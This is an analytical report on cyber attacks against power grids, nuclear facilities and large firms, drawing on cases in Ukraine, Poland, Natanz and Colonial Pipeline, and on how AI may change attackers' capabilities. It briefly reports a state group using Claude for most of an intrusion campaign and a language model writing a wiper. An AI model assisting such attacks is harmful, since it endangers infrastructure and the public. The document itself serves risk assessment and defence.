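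Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers are using 100 units of power and the grid has eight in reserve. If the grid loses five units of generation, the reserves cover the loss and customers notice nothing. If it loses 11, it is three units short. Automatic switches then disconnect about 3 per cent of demand, which cuts power to some districts but keeps it on in the rest.

Other automatic equipment protects the grid's hardware by disconnecting a faulty line or generator before it burns out. That usually contains the problem, but neighbouring lines and generators then carry more load and may disconnect too. Large blackouts often spread this way. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade in April 2025, and investigators found no sign of a cyber attack. Most customers had electricity again by the next morning.

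A grid's ability to split and restart also limits the damage. Part of a grid can sometimes disconnect and keep running as an *island*, if it has enough generation of its own. If the whole grid shuts down, operators have a plan to restart it. They begin with a few power stations that can start without outside power, use those to start others, and reconnect customers gradually.

The effect of an attack depends less on how many sites the attacker disables than on how much power they were producing, how suddenly it was lost, where the sites are and how quickly staff can restore them. Disabling thirty wind farms on a still day may remove almost no power from the grid. But an attacker can black out a town by disconnecting its local substations, even when the country has plenty of power.

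### Three blackouts in Ukraine

Attackers hit many parts of the power grid in western Ukraine at once on 23 December 2015. They disconnected about 30 substations and cut off power to 230,000 people. According to *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's 2021 article on Russian cyber operations, the outage affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population and about 0.015 per cent of its daily electricity consumption. Staff switched to manual control and restored supply within six hours.

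The attackers prepared for 19 months. They took about five months to get from the power companies' office computers to the control systems, and another 14 to learn how to operate those systems. All the affected companies discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on it.

The same group, Sandworm, which is linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, cut power to part of Kyiv a year later. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for this attack. Engineers ended the outage within 75 minutes, again by taking manual control. Maschmeyer's preparation periods for both attacks start in about May 2014, so they may partly include the same work.

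In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders stopped a Sandworm attack that officials said could have cut power to about two million people. The group caused an outage that October. Mandiant, the security company that investigated the outage, found that the intrusion had begun by June, so the preparation took at least four months. Mandiant did not say how many customers lost power, for how long, or how staff restored it. The outage coincided with missile strikes on the Ukrainian grid, so its separate effect is hard to judge.

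The two outages with known lengths were short, and in both cases people could do by hand what the attackers had stopped the computers from doing. This was probably easier in Ukraine because its older equipment still had manual controls and its staff knew how to use them. A more automated grid might take longer to recover, since few of the industrial organisations SANS surveyed could fully sustain manual operation for long.

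### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attack came during cold weather and snowstorms. It targeted the wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, published the main account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, in January 2026. The team concluded that a single attacker was behind all of it and wanted only to destroy, and compared the attacks to arson.

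At the farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that regional grid companies use to monitor and control each site. The companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too. Losing the output of all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time, but it might have destabilized a grid with fewer reserves or more dependence on those farms.

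Suspicious activity at the large heat and power plant went back to March 2025. Somebody had been stealing data and was particularly interested in the industrial control systems. CERT Polska thinks one attacker was probably behind both this activity and the December attack, but could not fully confirm it. On 29 December the attacker launched a *wiper*, a program that destroys data. The plant's security software stopped it after it had started running on more than 100 computers. The attacker tried a slightly altered version the same day, which also failed.

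The large plant kept supplying heat and power because a defence worked. The defences at the farms failed, but customers kept their electricity because the attackers had not stopped generation, and the grid could have managed without those farms anyway.

Politicians described the danger in stronger terms. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said the country had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Record. In July 2026, the UK government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. It seems to have confused them with the large plant's customers, who depend on the plant for heat, according to CERT Polska. Losing heat in a snowstorm would have been serious, but the technical findings don't support the claim that the national grid nearly failed.

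### The plant that did stop

In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed that the attackers had also hit a smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that the attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water, so the plant briefly stopped producing heat and electricity together. Customers noticed nothing, because operators responded quickly.

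The plant's owner did not realise this was an attack. It assumed that contractors doing maintenance on site that day had made a mistake, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. The details are in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Other stoppages that owners have blamed on faults or human error could also have been attacks, although nobody knows how many.

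The attackers had explored this plant's network for only about a week, compared with 14 months in Ukraine. The week was enough to stop a turbine but not to keep it stopped. Staff began recovery about two hours after the attackers became active that morning, while the attackers were still in the network, and reloaded the controllers from backups. Some of the attackers' other attempts failed, probably because they had not finished studying the equipment.

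CERT Polska traced the attack on this plant to one of the wind farms. A site that contributes little to the national supply can therefore matter for security if it is connected to sites that contribute more.

### Which Russian group, and whether AI helped

Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. The Slovak security company ESET blamed Sandworm with medium confidence, because the wiper and the attackers' methods resembled the group's earlier work, and Dragos reached a similar conclusion. CERT Polska blamed a different group, known as Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among other names, because the computers the attackers operated from largely matched the ones that group uses. The Hacker News (2026) describes the group as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). If CERT Polska is right, this is the first publicly known case of the group destroying anything rather than spying.

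The two findings could both be partly right. ESET has suggested that another group working with Sandworm may have prepared the access, and CERT Polska said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. In July 2026 the UK government and the European Union blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. All the investigators attribute the attack to Russia, so the dispute over which group did it matters little for judging what a capable state can do.

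CERT Polska believes a language model probably wrote most of the wiper the attackers used against the manufacturer. One part of the program was in a different style from the rest and had nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. Its method of destroying files seemed designed to save time but was much slower than simply overwriting them. The investigators did not report any AI-written code at the farms or at either heat and power plant.

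This is weak evidence about AI's potential, because the attack came months before Mythos Preview and the attackers may have used a poor model or used AI carelessly. But the attack suggests that a state could strike dozens of energy sites in a day without much help from AI. The AI-written wiper also had no distinctive features that could help identify its makers, which supports Murphy and Stone's expectation that AI will make attackers harder to trace.

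### When many sites fail for the same reason

Attackers could hit so many Polish farms in one day partly because many of the farms used the same equipment, set up in much the same way. The attackers could repeat what had worked elsewhere, and they seem to have automated some of it. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when many sites fail at once because they share a component, supplier or connection.

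The effect of sharing is easiest to see with an abstract example. Suppose a country has 30 sites, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in an attack. On average three will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that half or more fail together is

P(15 or more) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to 30

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of 30. This comes to about four in 100 million.

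Now suppose that the sites are individually secure but all depend on one component. It has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and if it does, all 30 sites go down. The average loss is still three sites, but the chance of losing all 30 is now one in ten. If three different components each served ten sites, the chance of losing all 30 would fall between those in the two cases.

| How the 30 sites are arranged | Average number lost | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that half or more fail | Chance that all fail |
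|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 3 | 96% | About 4 in 100 million | Practically zero |
| Three components, ten sites on each | 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One component shared by all | 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared equipment therefore makes losses rarer but much larger. That would be a reasonable trade-off for most businesses, but it is a bad one for a grid because reserves that easily cover a few lost sites may not cover 30. An owner who looks only at the average loss at its own site will see no difference between the three arrangements, so the people responsible for the whole grid have to track what the sites share.

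Diversity also limited the damage in Poland. At some farms, an operator's computer had a different password from the usual one, so the attackers failed to get into it and did not damage it.

Buying from several suppliers is not enough if their products contain the same component or if one contractor maintains them all. AI products could create new shared dependencies. Thapa and colleagues point out that otherwise unrelated organisations may rely on the same models, software libraries and cloud services, so an attacker who compromises one of these could affect every organisation that uses it. Diversity also makes maintenance harder, since a small utility with three kinds of controller has three sets of fixes to test and three kinds of spare part to store. It is probably better for neighbouring utilities to use different equipment from one another than for each to run a mixture.

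AI weakens the protection a grid gets from using different designs. If each design needs its own exploit, a small team may only be able to prepare for one or two, but an attacker who can develop exploits easily could prepare for all of them. AI could also raise the chance of success at each site, which disproportionately raises the chance that many sites fail at once. If the chance of each independent site failing rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the average loss triples, but the chance of losing half or more rises from about four in 100 million to 1.7 per cent. At 50 per cent, losing at least half is more likely than not.

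These figures are illustrations, and no real set of sites is fully independent, but they show why an attacker's reliability matters so much for a coordinated attack. Getting into three companies out of 30 is a good result for a spy but achieves very little for a saboteur who needs most of the 30 to fail on the same morning.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer gives a more general reason to doubt that cyber attacks can do large-scale damage on demand. Hackers depend on staying hidden inside other people's systems, and he argues that this forces them to compromise between *speed* (how soon an operation produces its effect), *intensity* (how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches) and *control* (how far they command the systems they are in and can predict what will happen). He calls this a trilemma because improving one usually makes the others worse.

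Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The attackers who tried to disrupt the 2014 presidential election had about two months to prepare after it was unexpectedly called. They overlooked the election commission's backups, and staff restored the system in time. The two attacks on the grid were more ambitious and took far longer. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, took six months and did enormous damage, but its makers largely lost control of it and it spread well beyond its intended victims. He judges that it was the only one of the five with a measurable effect on the balance of power.

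Poland fits this pattern fairly well. After a week of study, the attackers caused a stoppage at the smaller heat and power plant that backups soon ended, much as in the 2014 election. They reached many farms at once but had little effect at each.

Five operations by one country against one victim are a small basis for a general theory, though. The theory is also rather flexible, because it has three variables that can be traded against each other, so few results could clearly contradict it. BadRabbit, another of the five, took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and did much less harm, yet it counts as support because the attackers kept it under control. Healey (2022) objected that the low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use such operations for many purposes, but that the operations tend to work less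 well as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

The long preparation times Maschmeyer describes may partly reflect how states organise their hackers, rather than how slow hacking inherently is. A contributor to War on the Rocks blames the slow pace of American operations on an organisation that inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, and argues that some operations that take weeks or months could take hours under a different structure.

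### Whether AI relaxes the trade-off

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. He says this is because attackers can't confidently predict the effects, secrecy rules inside governments hinder them, and they can't assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most and that AI will ease it, mainly through agents that can work with some independence.

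Some simple arithmetic shows why this could matter for a grid. Suppose a specialist needs three months to study one site, so 30 sites require 90 months of specialist work. A team of ten would take nine months. If AI did two-thirds of the work, the same team would take three months, or could study 90 sites in the original nine. The attacker could have more speed or more targets without giving up either. (The numbers are invented, but the 14 months that the attackers in Ukraine spent learning how to operate the equipment is the sort of work that a model might shorten.)

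Evidence that AI can replace skilled labour has grown stronger. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made attack skills much more widely available than the chatbots in RAND's earlier trial had, even to people with no special expertise. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) had warned that new AI developments might help attackers more than defenders.

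Maschmeyer disagrees. In April 2026 he argued that AI lets attackers do more work faster, but does not necessarily make them more reliable at getting the result they want. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer 2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 targets in 2025. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the group got into only a small number of the targets. He thinks that AI favours defenders because models are good at detection, which defenders depend on, and poor at deception, which attackers depend on. This advantage should be greatest in large organisations, which have more data for a model to analyse. *Deception and Detection*, an academic article by Maschmeyer, sets out the theory more fully.

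Part of this argument was soon outdated. It relied on models being bad at producing original exploits, but Mythos Preview, announced the same month, turned out to be very good at it. The success rate in the Chinese case also comes from a 2025 model. Maschmeyer's claim about deception could still be right, because staying hidden is a different skill from writing exploits, and most of the tests on simulated networks had no defenders looking for the intruder.

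Maschmeyer's conclusion also depends on conditions that power grids may not meet. Defenders have to adopt AI as attackers do and patch the flaws it finds. He expects poorly protected organisations to suffer most because they can do neither. AI may make a national grid company safer but leave the small generators and local utilities connected to it more exposed. He adds that if defences do improve, a frustrated state might gamble on one dramatic strike, with a greater risk of escalation.

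Even if AI supplied unlimited labour, an attacker would still struggle to control the effects of an attack, especially one on many sites. The attacker can rehearse on a copy of one controller, but can only simulate how a whole national grid's reserves, automatic protection and human operators would respond, and the simulation may be wrong.

Preparing attacks at more sites also gives defenders more chances to notice. If each of 30 hidden intrusions has a 5 per cent chance of discovery before the chosen day, the chance that at least one owner finds something is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If the attackers use the same tools everywhere, every other owner can learn what to look for from one discovery. This helps only if somebody acts on the warning, and nobody acted on it in Ukraine in 2015.

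### Footholds prepared in advance

A state can get around the problem of speed by doing the slow work years in advance. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and several partner agencies warned that the group had broken into American organisations in energy, water, transport and communications, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought many of the targets had little value for spying, and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. China denies any involvement.

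Volt Typhoon's targets include a small utility as well as large companies. Dragos found that the group had been inside the public power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. Public accounts describe access and stolen information, but none reports that the group has disrupted a grid.

The agencies mostly described footholds in office networks, and an intruder there must still complete the later stages of an attack to cause a blackout. Footholds also stop working as owners replace equipment, change passwords and patch software. A state that holds hundreds of them needs people to check and repair them, and can't know how many will work when it attacks.

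With AI, this upkeep could take much less work, and intruders could sort through stolen documents to decide which sites are worth keeping access to. Defenders can also use AI models to search years of records for small irregularities, which may make intruders easier to find. Volt Typhoon built its known footholds before AI models could do much of this work, so a patient state can build such footholds without them.

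### How plausible each outcome is

Local outages lasting some hours are clearly plausible, because attackers have caused several in Ukraine. AI reduces the preparation needed and may let less experienced groups try. More such outages seem likely over the next few years, mainly at small operators with exposed or badly maintained equipment. Many attempts will probably fail, or stop a generator without anyone losing power, as happened in Britain.

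Disruption at several sites on the same day is plausible too, at least when a state is responsible, and the attack in Poland shows that it doesn't require advanced AI. It is harder to say whether customers would notice. Polish customers might well have noticed if the attackers had also stopped the large heat and power plant, since homes that depend on one plant for heat can't draw on the national grid's reserves. With AI doing more of the preparation, a state could probably reach more sites or have a greater effect at each. It is reasonable to expect several local outages at once, with most supply restored within hours or a few days. Restoration could take longer where attackers have destroyed equipment and the owners have no spares.

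A national blackout lasting weeks is much less plausible. The attacker would have to disable more generation or transmission than the reserves could cover, then prevent operators in every region from running the grid manually or restarting it for as long as the blackout was meant to last. No publicly known cyber attack has come close to doing this. Russia had years of access to Ukrainian power companies and a strong motive to use it, yet since 2022 it has relied mainly on missiles and drones to damage the grid. These strikes have destroyed a large share of Ukraine's generating capacity and caused long rolling power cuts, but engineers have kept reconnecting what was left.

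That record comes almost entirely from a time when skilled labour was scarce, so we can't use it to rule out what a state with thousands of capable AI agents might do. A short national blackout is easier to imagine than a long one, because grids occasionally collapse by accident and an attack on an already strained grid could set off a cascade. To cause a long one, attackers would probably have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or time the attack to coincide with bombing or a natural disaster. The risk is greatest where many sites depend on the same supplier or connection and where staff can no longer run the grid by hand. Grid companies can change both of these conditions, however capable AI models become.

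## Nuclear facilities as targets

A grid's reserves can usually cover the sudden loss of a nuclear power station, so nuclear sites differ from other targets mainly in the radioactive material they hold. No publicly known cyber attack has released any of this material, and only one, the Stuxnet malware attack on an Iranian enrichment plant, has wrecked nuclear equipment.

### Reactors, fuel plants and offices

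A digital intrusion at a nuclear power plant is far more likely to interrupt the electricity supply than to kill people, although the worst reactor accident would be very serious. The UK's National Risk Register describes an attack on a reactor's computers that could force the operator to shut it down as a precaution. The Record reports that the register recorded no risk of radiological contamination in that case, but warned that the interruption could be especially long because of the regulatory controls around nuclear safety and security. A 1,000-megawatt reactor shut down for 30 days would lose 720,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth about £50 million at an assumed price of £70 per megawatt-hour.

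An enrichment plant increases the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas at high speed in thousands of delicate centrifuges. An intruder who controlled the centrifuges could break them. The gas is toxic but only weakly radioactive, so a leak would mainly be a chemical danger to people nearby. Factories that make reactor fuel have similar hazards, plus a small risk of an accidental chain reaction. Sites that store or reprocess used fuel hold much more dangerous material. In 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest such site, £332,500 for years of poor cyber security. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

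Nuclear companies and their contractors also have office networks that hold staff records, drawings and emails. An intruder there can steal or lock data but can't directly affect a reactor. These networks are probably the most exposed part of the industry. According to The Record, the NCSC considers ransomware "almost certainly" the most likely disruptive threat to the civil nuclear sector.

### What stands between an intrusion and a release

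To cause a radioactive release from a reactor, an attacker would have to prevent the plant from ending the chain reaction or from cooling the fuel, and the radioactive material would then have to escape several physical barriers.

Ordinary control computers adjust a reactor's power. A separate protection system measures temperature, pressure and other conditions, and shuts the reactor down if any of them passes a limit, regardless of the control computers' commands. In most pressurised water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the fuel. If the current stops, the rods fall in under their own weight and end the chain reaction, so a power failure shuts the reactor down.

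The protection system has several channels, so that one fault can't disable it. Suppose it has four and needs any two to work. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance that the system fails is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

When p is one in 100, this comes to about four in a million. But the formula describes random faults, not deliberate attacks. If all four channels run the same software, an exploit that works on one may work on all. Engineers therefore add *diversity*, a backup that does the same job with different technology. Some backups are *hardwired*, meaning they use wires and switches instead of software and so contain no code to exploit. Staff can also shut the reactor down by hand.

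Reactor fuel remains dangerous after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating it. The heat is about 6 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown and about half a per cent a day later. At that point, a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 15 megawatts. Pumps have to carry this heat away, and if the plant loses outside power, they depend on diesel generators and batteries. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled most of the backup power and three cores melted.

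To release radioactive material from a reactor, an attacker would have to keep cooling disabled for hours while staff tried to restore it, at many plants with portable pumps and generators. The material would also have to escape the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel and, at most plants, a thick containment building. A cyberattack can't breach that building directly, though a badly overheated core can eventually damage it.

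Isolation from outside networks protects a nuclear plant's digital parts. US rules require safety systems to be isolated from other systems or to have send-only communication with them, according to a 2003 announcement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. With a send-only connection, office staff can see the plant's readings but can't send anything back.

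These layers make a release very unlikely, but not impossible. Safety calculations mostly cover accidents, in which faults are unintentional and instruments usually give staff accurate readings. An attacker might try to cause several faults at once and hide them from staff.

### Stuxnet and its limits

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant run at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. An early version also interfered with a system that protected the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

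*Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons* (Singer, 2015) describes how Ralph Langner, an expert on the safety of large industrial computer systems, helped uncover Stuxnet. Its makers had used four zero-days, an extraordinary number for one program at the time. They also knew in detail how Iran had arranged its centrifuges. According to American press reports, the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together and tested it on centrifuges of the same type, though neither government has acknowledged this. Stuxnet infected the network at the Natanz plant even though that network was isolated from the internet. It also spread to about 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with the plant.

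The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet contradicted three conclusions many commentators had drawn from it: that cyber weapons would help weak countries against strong ones, favour attackers over defenders and undermine deterrence. Strong countries had used it against a weaker one and gained only a little. Turning knowledge of flaws into a weapon that did the intended damage was complex, which made attack harder and defence more feasible than people assumed. He also argued that cyber attacks appeal most to states when deterrence is working, since a state that feared no retaliation could use more direct force.

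The argument relies heavily on one operation, and the public can't study undiscovered operations. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, Lindsay debated the argument with Lucas Kello, who had written of a "cyber revolution" that endangered existing theory and statecraft.

AI considerably changes the part of Lindsay's case that concerns exploits. Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system, so the flaws that made Stuxnet look so expensive might now be among the cheaper components of such a weapon. Anyone building one would still need to know how the plant was built, own similar centrifuges to test on and get the program onto an isolated network. Lindsay's point about complexity therefore holds better for the weapon as a whole than for its exploits. His point about deterrence doesn't depend on the price of exploits.

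### Four intrusions that did not reach safety systems

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was spreading across the internet with no particular target, infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It flooded the plant's network with traffic, and a display that helps operators monitor the reactor's safety was unavailable for four hours and 50 minutes, according to an information notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The plant's process computer also failed.

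SecurityFocus (2003) reported that staff had believed a firewall protected the network. According to the NRC's announcement, a contractor had set up an unprotected connection to the company's corporate network, through which the worm entered. The plant's computer engineers also didn't know about a fix that Microsoft had released more than six months earlier.

The worm did not endanger the public. The display had an analogue backup that kept working, and neither failed system controlled the reactor. Operators use the failed systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but an NRC spokesman told CBS News that they don't formally count as safety equipment. The reactor had also been shut down for almost a year, after workers found a hole in the steel cap of its vessel. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how staff would have coped without the display with the reactor at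 full power.

The next three cases involved deliberate intruders. In December 2014 someone published files stolen from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, and demanded that the company close three reactors. The files included reactor drawings, manuals and details of more than 10,000 employees. The company kept the reactors running and said their control systems were separate from the affected network. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

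In 2017 intruders got into the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. The computers they reached had no direct connection to industrial controls. An indictment that the US Justice Department unsealed in 2022 accuses three officers of the FSB's Centre 16 of the intrusion. Britain and the European Union later blamed the same unit for the attack on Poland's energy sites. If both accusations are correct, the unit that only gained access to the plant's business network in 2017 was willing to destroy energy equipment eight years later.

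In October 2019, India's state nuclear company confirmed that it had found malware on an internet-connected computer in the administrative network of the Kudankulam plant. A plant official had denied the day before that an attack was possible. The company said the network was isolated from the plant's critical systems, which were unaffected. Security researchers linked the malware to North Korea.

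| Incident | What the attack reached | Control or safety equipment reached? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, found in 2010 | Centrifuge controllers | Yes, including a protection system in an early version | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed, by one estimate |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Plant network | Monitoring computers only | Safety display lost for nearly five hours |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 2014 | Company data | No, according to the company | Stolen documents published |
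| Wolf Creek, 2017 | Business network | No | Unauthorised access |
| Kudankulam, 2019 | Administrative network | No, according to the company | Malware infection |

Other incidents may have stayed secret. A dedicated rule has required American plants to notify the NRC of certain cyber events, but the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) reports that no plant has ever submitted a notification under it. Plants have instead reported incidents through the general channels for safety and security events, so the lack of notifications under the rule doesn't show that no incidents occurred.

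### Digital upgrades and new reactors

Much of the protection at older reactors comes from analogue equipment, which owners are gradually replacing as spare parts run out. Digital replacements can check themselves for faults and give staff better information. But they also bring software into places that had none, so the same flaw may exist in several systems or plants.

Remote monitoring adds connections. Cloud services and internet-connected devices will give attackers more ways in and let malware spread more easily, according to slides about emerging risks on ONR's website. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched an AI assistant for American nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Even an assistant with no access to the controls can matter for security, because an intruder with a stolen login could use it to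 find the right engineering document as quickly as staff can.

New reactor designs could make some attacks less dangerous. Many rely on *passive* cooling, in which gravity and the natural circulation of water or air remove heat without pumps. Smaller reactors also have less heat to remove. But some developers want to operate several reactors with fewer staff or remotely, which would make the reactors more dependent on communications and leave fewer people on site to take over.

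The NRC has written a separate cyber security rule for new reactor designs, which lets an owner use lighter protection if an attack on the reactor could do little harm. This is sensible where a reactor can cool itself safely for days without any computer. The rule protects the electricity supply less well, since an attack can stop a reactor for months without releasing radioactive material.

### What the rules require

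The main American rule, 10 CFR 73.54 (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*), dates from 2009. It covers the computers a plant uses for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting systems whose failure would harm those functions. The plant's owner must identify these systems and protect them in several layers, so that the owner can still detect an attack, limit its effects and recover if one defence fails. The owner must also assess the security of any change before making it, and have a plan for correcting the flaws that an attacker used.

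In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to limit the rule to fewer systems. The commission refused in 2021.

Owners must protect these computers against attacks up to the *design basis threat*, the official description of the attackers a plant has to withstand. The details are secret, but the NRC's 2026 proposal describes it as focused on non-state actors. The distinction between state and non-state attackers meant more when only states could afford a stock of zero-days. If a criminal group can now build exploits that once required a government's budget, the regulator has to decide whether its idea of a non-state attacker is still realistic.

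The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and security, published *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* in 2021. The guide recommends that operators rank systems by how much harm their compromise could cause, give the most important ones the strictest protection, and group systems into zones with controlled connections between them. The guidance isn't binding, so each country decides how much of it to turn into law.

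In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of American nuclear security rules that would cut about 19 per cent of the controls in its main cyber security guidance, in order to concentrate on safety and security rather than general cyber security hygiene. Plants could also let staff view sensitive security information on networked computers, with set protections, instead of only on standalone ones. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the changes would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the plan an attempt to save reactor owners money and argues that it would make plants more vulnerable to attacks that could cause meltdowns.

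That criticism covers the whole proposal, including changes to armed guards and drills, so it isn't specific evidence about the cyber security changes. On those, the NRC reasonably argues that staff who spend less time on unimportant controls can spend more on important ones. But Davis-Besse's two failures, an undocumented connection and a missed update, were lapses in basic security practice, and AI helps attackers most with this kind of mistake. The proposal's discussion of cyber security doesn't cover AI-assisted attacks. The changes were probably not yet in force in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

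British authorities have been more explicit about AI. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the National Risk Register of July 2026 warns of AI-enhanced cyber attacks on civil nuclear plants and of insider threats. The slides on ONR's website list AI among the short-term risks, along with ransomware and espionage. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that in October ONR judged the industry safe and secure but its cyber security "maturity" below the expected level. The warnings about AI are forecasts, and they don't report attacks on reactors or estimate how much AI has increased the risk.

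### Which barriers AI weakens

AI-assisted exploit development most clearly weakens the outer barriers. Nuclear companies' offices run the same operating systems and browsers as other offices, so they are exposed to the same many newly found flaws. A contractor's forgotten connection, like the one at Davis-Besse, is also more dangerous if an intruder can quickly find a flaw in the systems it reaches.

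Digital equipment inside the plant is a harder target, because it is specialised and attackers can rarely get a copy to practise on. But AI makes it less safe to assume that nobody will make the effort to find its flaws. When exploits take little effort to develop, software diversity gives less protection, as does varied equipment on a grid, but a hardwired backup remains fully effective.

AI-assisted exploit development only partly weakens the protection that isolation gives a nuclear facility. No exploit can send data backwards through a connection that physically carries it one way. But people bring laptops, updates and storage devices into isolated areas, and an exploit may work on whatever they carry. AI could also help an intruder understand stolen drawings, though it probably couldn't help them learn how a particular plant's staff would respond.

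AI-assisted exploit development can't defeat safety barriers that have no software flaws, however good the models become. At a nuclear facility, these barriers include gravity, concrete, manual switches, the supply of cooling water, and the training of operators to distrust suspicious readings.

The overall risk can still rise. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of entering the office network, then 10 per cent of crossing into the plant, then 30 per cent of disrupting its digital controls. The chance of disruption is about 1 per cent. Suppose also that only one disruption in 10,000 would get past the safety systems and physical barriers and cause a release, which makes the chance of a release about one in a million. If AI tripled each of the first three chances, disruption would rise to 24 per cent and a release to about one in 41,000. Both would be 27 times as likely as before,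 even though AI had done nothing to the last barrier. (These numbers are invented, and an attacker who can disrupt controls at will might also have better odds against what remains.)

With numbers like these, an unnecessary shutdown is still thousands of times more likely than a release. A shutdown would be expensive and frightening, and it could hurt a country already short of power. But the safety systems are meant to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong.

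## Large firms as targets and as routes into infrastructure

Some companies supply so much fuel, food or transport that a stoppage at one affects the public much as a power cut does. Others make equipment for utilities or maintain it remotely, so an intruder who gets into one supplier may be able to reach many utilities. Most detailed public cases of AI-run intrusions also involve companies and government offices, not industrial plants.

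### How an office breach stops physical work

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 its staff found ransomware on the office network and shut down the whole pipeline in little more than an hour. They restarted it on 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out.

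Colonial shut down the pipeline itself; the criminals had not disabled the pumping equipment. Joseph Blount, the chief executive at the time, told the US Senate that the company did this to keep the ransomware from reaching its control systems. Some press reports said it was also worried about billing, because a pipeline company can't charge for deliveries it hasn't recorded. The attackers got in without an exploit, using a stolen password for an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half of it.

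The disruption at Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, lasted much longer. After an attack in late August 2025, the company shut down its internal IT systems and suspended production at its main British plants, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. The halt began on 1 September and lasted about five weeks. A car factory needs those systems to order parts, match them to vehicles and ship finished cars.

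The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber attacks by their economic damage, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover hack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected 5,000 businesses (MCAC, *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history*, 2025). Most of that cost came from lost production at the carmaker and its suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025).

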